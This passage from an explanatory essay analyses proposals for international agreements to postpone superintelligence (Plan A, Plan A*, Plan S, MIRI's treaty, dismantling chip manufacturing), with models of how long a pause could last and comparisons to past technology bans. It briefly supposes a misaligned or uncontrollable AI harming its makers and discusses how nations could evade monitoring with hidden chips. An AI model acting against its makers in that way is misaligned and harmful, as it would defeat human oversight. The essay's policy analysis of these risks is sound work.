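Governments could also choose to stop AI development, which would make premise 5 of the postponement argument false. Unlike most accidents, an agreement could block several routes to dangerous AI at once. But governments would have to keep those routes blocked while AI still offered money and military advantage.

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 to make the arrival of superintelligence safer by postponing it, and it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Other designs would delay superintelligence for longer, and they differ mainly in whether they restrict chips, research or both.

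### What each design would restrict

Under Plan A, the world's computing power keeps growing, but in places where both governments can inspect it. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, auditors can follow each new chip to a licensed data centre because only a few companies design or manufacture AI chips. To find existing chips, the governments use sales records and look for the huge buildings that house most of them. The scenario's team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of these existing chips.

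Regulators meanwhile slow work on new algorithms, so that most progress comes from larger training runs. Algorithms are harder to control than chips, which inspectors can count, because a researcher can memorise an algorithm and take it anywhere. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. Companies then pause for about five years and use these systems for safety research before developing more capable ones.

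A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement proposes the reverse, called Plan A*. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms advance as fast as the remaining chips allowed. The commenter guesses that in many scenarios this would by itself gain 15 to 30 years. Part of that gain would come from slower algorithmic progress, if Whitfill and colleagues are right that such progress depends on compute.

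The research equation used earlier for a freeze gives a delay of 15 to 30 years if dangerous AI needs roughly 200 to 900 times today's effective compute. If it needs only ten times as much, the delay is less than three years. So the guess is reasonable only if dangerous AI is still fairly far off.

Plan S, another branch of the scenario, bans all AI research that uses a lot of compute. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, governments could enforce this with declarations and physical inspections. Nobody would train large new models, so inspectors would not need to see anyone's algorithms. In the scenario, the world follows Plan S for about six months in 2029 before moving to Plan A. Some people want a version that lasts more than 25 years.

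Another commenter proposes that the United States, China and their allies destroy many existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, and break up the engineering teams. The commenter estimates that if the agreement later failed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Governments could use that time to revive the agreement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict both chips and research. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach the training limit.

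Without the restrictions on research, better methods would gradually make the limit on compute less effective. If algorithms kept improving 3× a year, a legal training run could match Grok 4 in less than six years. At 1.37× a year, it would take about 20 years.

MIRI wants the treaty to last until people can develop superintelligence safely. An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), warns that this could take decades of dedicated research. It argues that governments should at least build the legal and technical means to halt AI, a step people could support even if they don't think a halt is needed now.

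| Design | Chips | Algorithms | Intended or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Keep growing, under inspection | Regulators slow them | 10 years |
| Plan A* | Heavily restricted | Advance slowly for lack of chips | 15–30 years |
| Plan S | Inspected, with no large-scale AI research | Only small-scale research | Over 25 years in the version some prefer |
| Dismantling the chip industry | Many destroyed, few or none made | Advance slowly for lack of chips | Up to a century, plus 10–20 years to rebuild |
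| MIRI's treaty | Monitored, with a limit on training | Dangerous research banned | Until development is safe, perhaps decades |

### Restricting ideas as well as chips

Limits on data centres would not stop somebody from discovering a far more efficient algorithm. Like Byrnes, one critic of Plan A thinks researchers will probably find and publish a method that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. The critic wants governments to require security clearances for advanced AI research and to punish people who spread what they learn. The United States already restricts what experts may publish about nuclear weapons and some military uses of radar.

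Opponents first object that secrecy would make regulation worse. Under Plan A, companies publish almost all their research, so outside experts can check a company's case that its new system is safe. If companies kept their research secret, officials would have to rely on the company's own employees, who have an obvious interest in the system being judged safe. Plan A would also let more safety researchers study the latest systems.

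They also doubt that secrecy would stop governments. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both states would learn about any breakthrough, and each could run the new system without telling the other. The critic accepts that this would very probably still end in human extinction, but defends secrecy as a way to delay the breakthrough.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects. About 67% would leak if companies published their research, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site but could go home, and 14% if they lived on the site and could not communicate with anyone outside. On these figures, a secure site that researchers could leave would reduce leaks only modestly. Isolating researchers would reduce leaks much more, but it would be very hard to impose on a whole field for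 decades.

AI Futures Project argues that openness would itself slow research, because a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals can copy immediately. But researchers like to publish, and DeepMind and early OpenAI attracted talented people partly by letting them. A commenter reports that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, found this objection compelling and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

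A supporter of dismantling the chip industry thinks regulation could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress, because regulators would be short of staff, distracted by unrelated complaints and unsure which of many small improvements mattered. By the time they understood a risky new technique, companies in several countries would have copied it.

If so, it would not delay progress much by itself. Suppose training compute keeps growing 5× a year and algorithmic progress falls from 3× to 1.7× a year. Effective compute then grows 8.7× a year instead of 15×, and any given gap in effective compute takes only 25% longer to close. Plan A therefore depends heavily on its other main rule, a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together.

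The case for restricting research also depends on how likely a sudden leap in efficiency is. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that drastic design improvements that work with far less compute than frontier models use have been rare. That fits the MIT finding that the largest past gains came from methods that work best at scale. But a rare event has more chances to happen during an agreement that lasts decades. At a hypothetical 1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one leap in thirty years would be about 26%.

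Until such a leap happens, training on small machines is a poor way to evade the rules. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on scattered computers has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Limits on chips could therefore work well for some years without limits on research, but relying on chip limits alone for several decades would be risky.

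### How long a deal might last

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten essays and some of the scenario, gives several reasons not to plan for a very long pause. One is that agreements break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also use them to build a dangerous military AI, though the scenario's team thinks this would take more than a decade. And once university-grade hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might be doing it.

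A contributor to Plan A puts the chance that an international pause would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide error bars. If the risk were the same in every five-year period, a deal would have about a 39% chance of surviving ten years intact and a 6% chance of surviving thirty. The risk would probably fall over time, since a deal that survives its first crises may be sturdier than average.

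Supporters of a longer halt think the world might become safer in the meantime. One supporter hopes that the great powers of 2126 will get along as well as France and Germany do now. Others want to use the time to raise human intelligence through genetic engineering, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's team considers this less important, and according to one reply, a large increase across the whole population would take at least 40 years. Either outcome would require the halt to last much longer than most arms-control treaties have.

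Governments would also have to sign such an agreement. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, the team estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Kokotajlo, who heads the project, adds that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If a deal has a 20% chance of happening and a 6% chance of surviving thirty years, the chance of a thirty-year agreement is about 1%. This estimate is crude, but the odds would have to be many times better for agreements to be a strong objection to premise 5.

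Most of the objections collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) are about politics. Some critics think China would never accept staying behind, or that America would never give up its lead. The writer Ramez Naam thinks the controls would lead to authoritarian government. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suggests that both sides of the debate agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would keep to such an agreement, because AI developers have already rushed past many supposed warning signs.

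Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks people working with AI on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. But he sees some chance that the attempt would produce evidence alarming enough for governments to switch to Plan S. A short agreement might therefore lead to a longer one.

### Why growing compute shortens an agreement

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their systems but continue safety research, and either might secretly break the agreement. The follower's progress each month is

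own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, which at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn, so a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

As in Gan's other model of a pause, compute keeps doubling every six months, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast. After two years, the follower's own research could run four times as fast as at the start. A secret project could then catch up in 5.7 months, even though the capability gap has not changed.

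If the follower breaks the agreement, the leader must discover the violation and restart its own work before the follower catches up. The less time the follower needs, the closer and more expensive the monitoring must be, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring reaches the gain from the pause in month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, and the agreement is not worth keeping after that.

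| Conditions | How long both countries can gain from cooperating |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Gan's figures show why a five-year pause with growing compute needs cheap monitoring, a fast response or both. They do not predict when Plan A would fail, because Gan's example starts from less capable AI than Plan A's pause does.

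The problem is even harder when rivals have equal compute. A follower six months behind could then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

An agreement that also limited hardware could last much longer. If compute stopped growing, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months for as long as the freeze lasted. If compute grew 1.4× a year instead of fourfold, catch-up time would fall to the critical 6.9 months after about seven and a half years. This is a good argument for Plan A* over Plan A if the aim is a pause of many years. But the model leaves out new methods that researchers elsewhere might publish, which would shorten the warning time even with frozen hardware.

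The dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, although governments may care more about letting a rival inspect their data centres. Even when both countries would gain from cooperating, they may still race because each expects the other to race. The exact number of months therefore matters less than the reason it shrinks, which applies whenever compute keeps growing during a pause.

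Plan A proposes that if the agreement collapses, governments should limit the damage by destroying the data centres built since it was made. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If governments failed to destroy this extra compute, it could make the renewed race much faster than the original one.

Dismantling the chip industry avoids that problem but makes a hidden stock of chips more valuable. In its reply to the proposal, AI Futures Project imagines a secret project with 100,000 chips that keeps improving its algorithms while everyone else has almost none. The proposal's supporter thinks that spies would probably find such a project and that most of its chips would break after about five years. But even at the 9% yearly failure rate discussed earlier, 62% would still work then.

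### Valuable technologies that people left unbuilt

People have gone without some feasible and valuable technologies for decades. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, listed examples in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and AI Impacts has studied several under the name "resisted technological temptations". These lists show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because people compiled them by looking for successes.

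Human cloning is a clear example. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban it, most people find it repugnant, and the high failure rate in animals suggests it would be dangerous for mothers and babies. Demand is also weak, because people who want children nearly always have better options. AI raises safety worries too, but demand for it is strong. Governments also fear falling behind in AI, whereas a country that gives up cloning has little reason to fear one that doesn't.

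The supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 flew for airlines and nothing has replaced them. They burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. AI is expensive too, but its customers keep paying and the price of any given ability falls quickly. The noise ban was also easy to enforce because everyone below could hear a violation. It has lasted half a century but may be ending, since President Trump ordered regulators in June 2025 to repeal it.

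One of Grace's examples involved a much more valuable technology. American rules blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Regulators acted after signs that an early vaccine might have harmed some children. Most of the people who would have benefited lived in poor countries and had little influence over American rules. A regulator could similarly demand proof that an AI system is safe before its release, but AI companies have far more money and political influence than those patients did.

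Nearly every country gave up the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, even though companies profited from them. Manufacturers could afford to switch to substitutes. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, but a halt would require a smaller sacrifice if people could keep using existing AI, which Plan S and MIRI's treaty both allow.

Some bans have failed because a small group could break them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, against a broad scientific consensus. China imprisoned him, and no one is known to have repeated the experiment. That record is good enough for gene editing, but a single violation of an AI ban could be fatal if it produced an uncontrollable superintelligence.

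The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly violated it for nearly two decades by running an enormous weapons programme. The treaty had no inspection system, and laboratories that make weapons can look much like those that make vaccines.

Limits on nuclear weapons have worked better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Making the material for a bomb usually takes large industrial plants, which inspectors and satellites can often find. Security guarantees from the great powers also gave many countries less reason to build their own.

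Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them, whereas a misaligned AI could harm its makers. This should make AI easier to restrain, because a government that believed in this danger would have reason to stop even if its rivals did not. But many officials do not believe in it, and those who do may still trust their own developers to avoid it.

For now, inspectors could monitor frontier AI much as they monitor nuclear material, because training it takes huge data centres full of chips from a few suppliers. If dangerous AI could be trained on modest hardware, monitoring it would be more like monitoring work on biological weapons or gene editing, which can be done in a small hidden laboratory.
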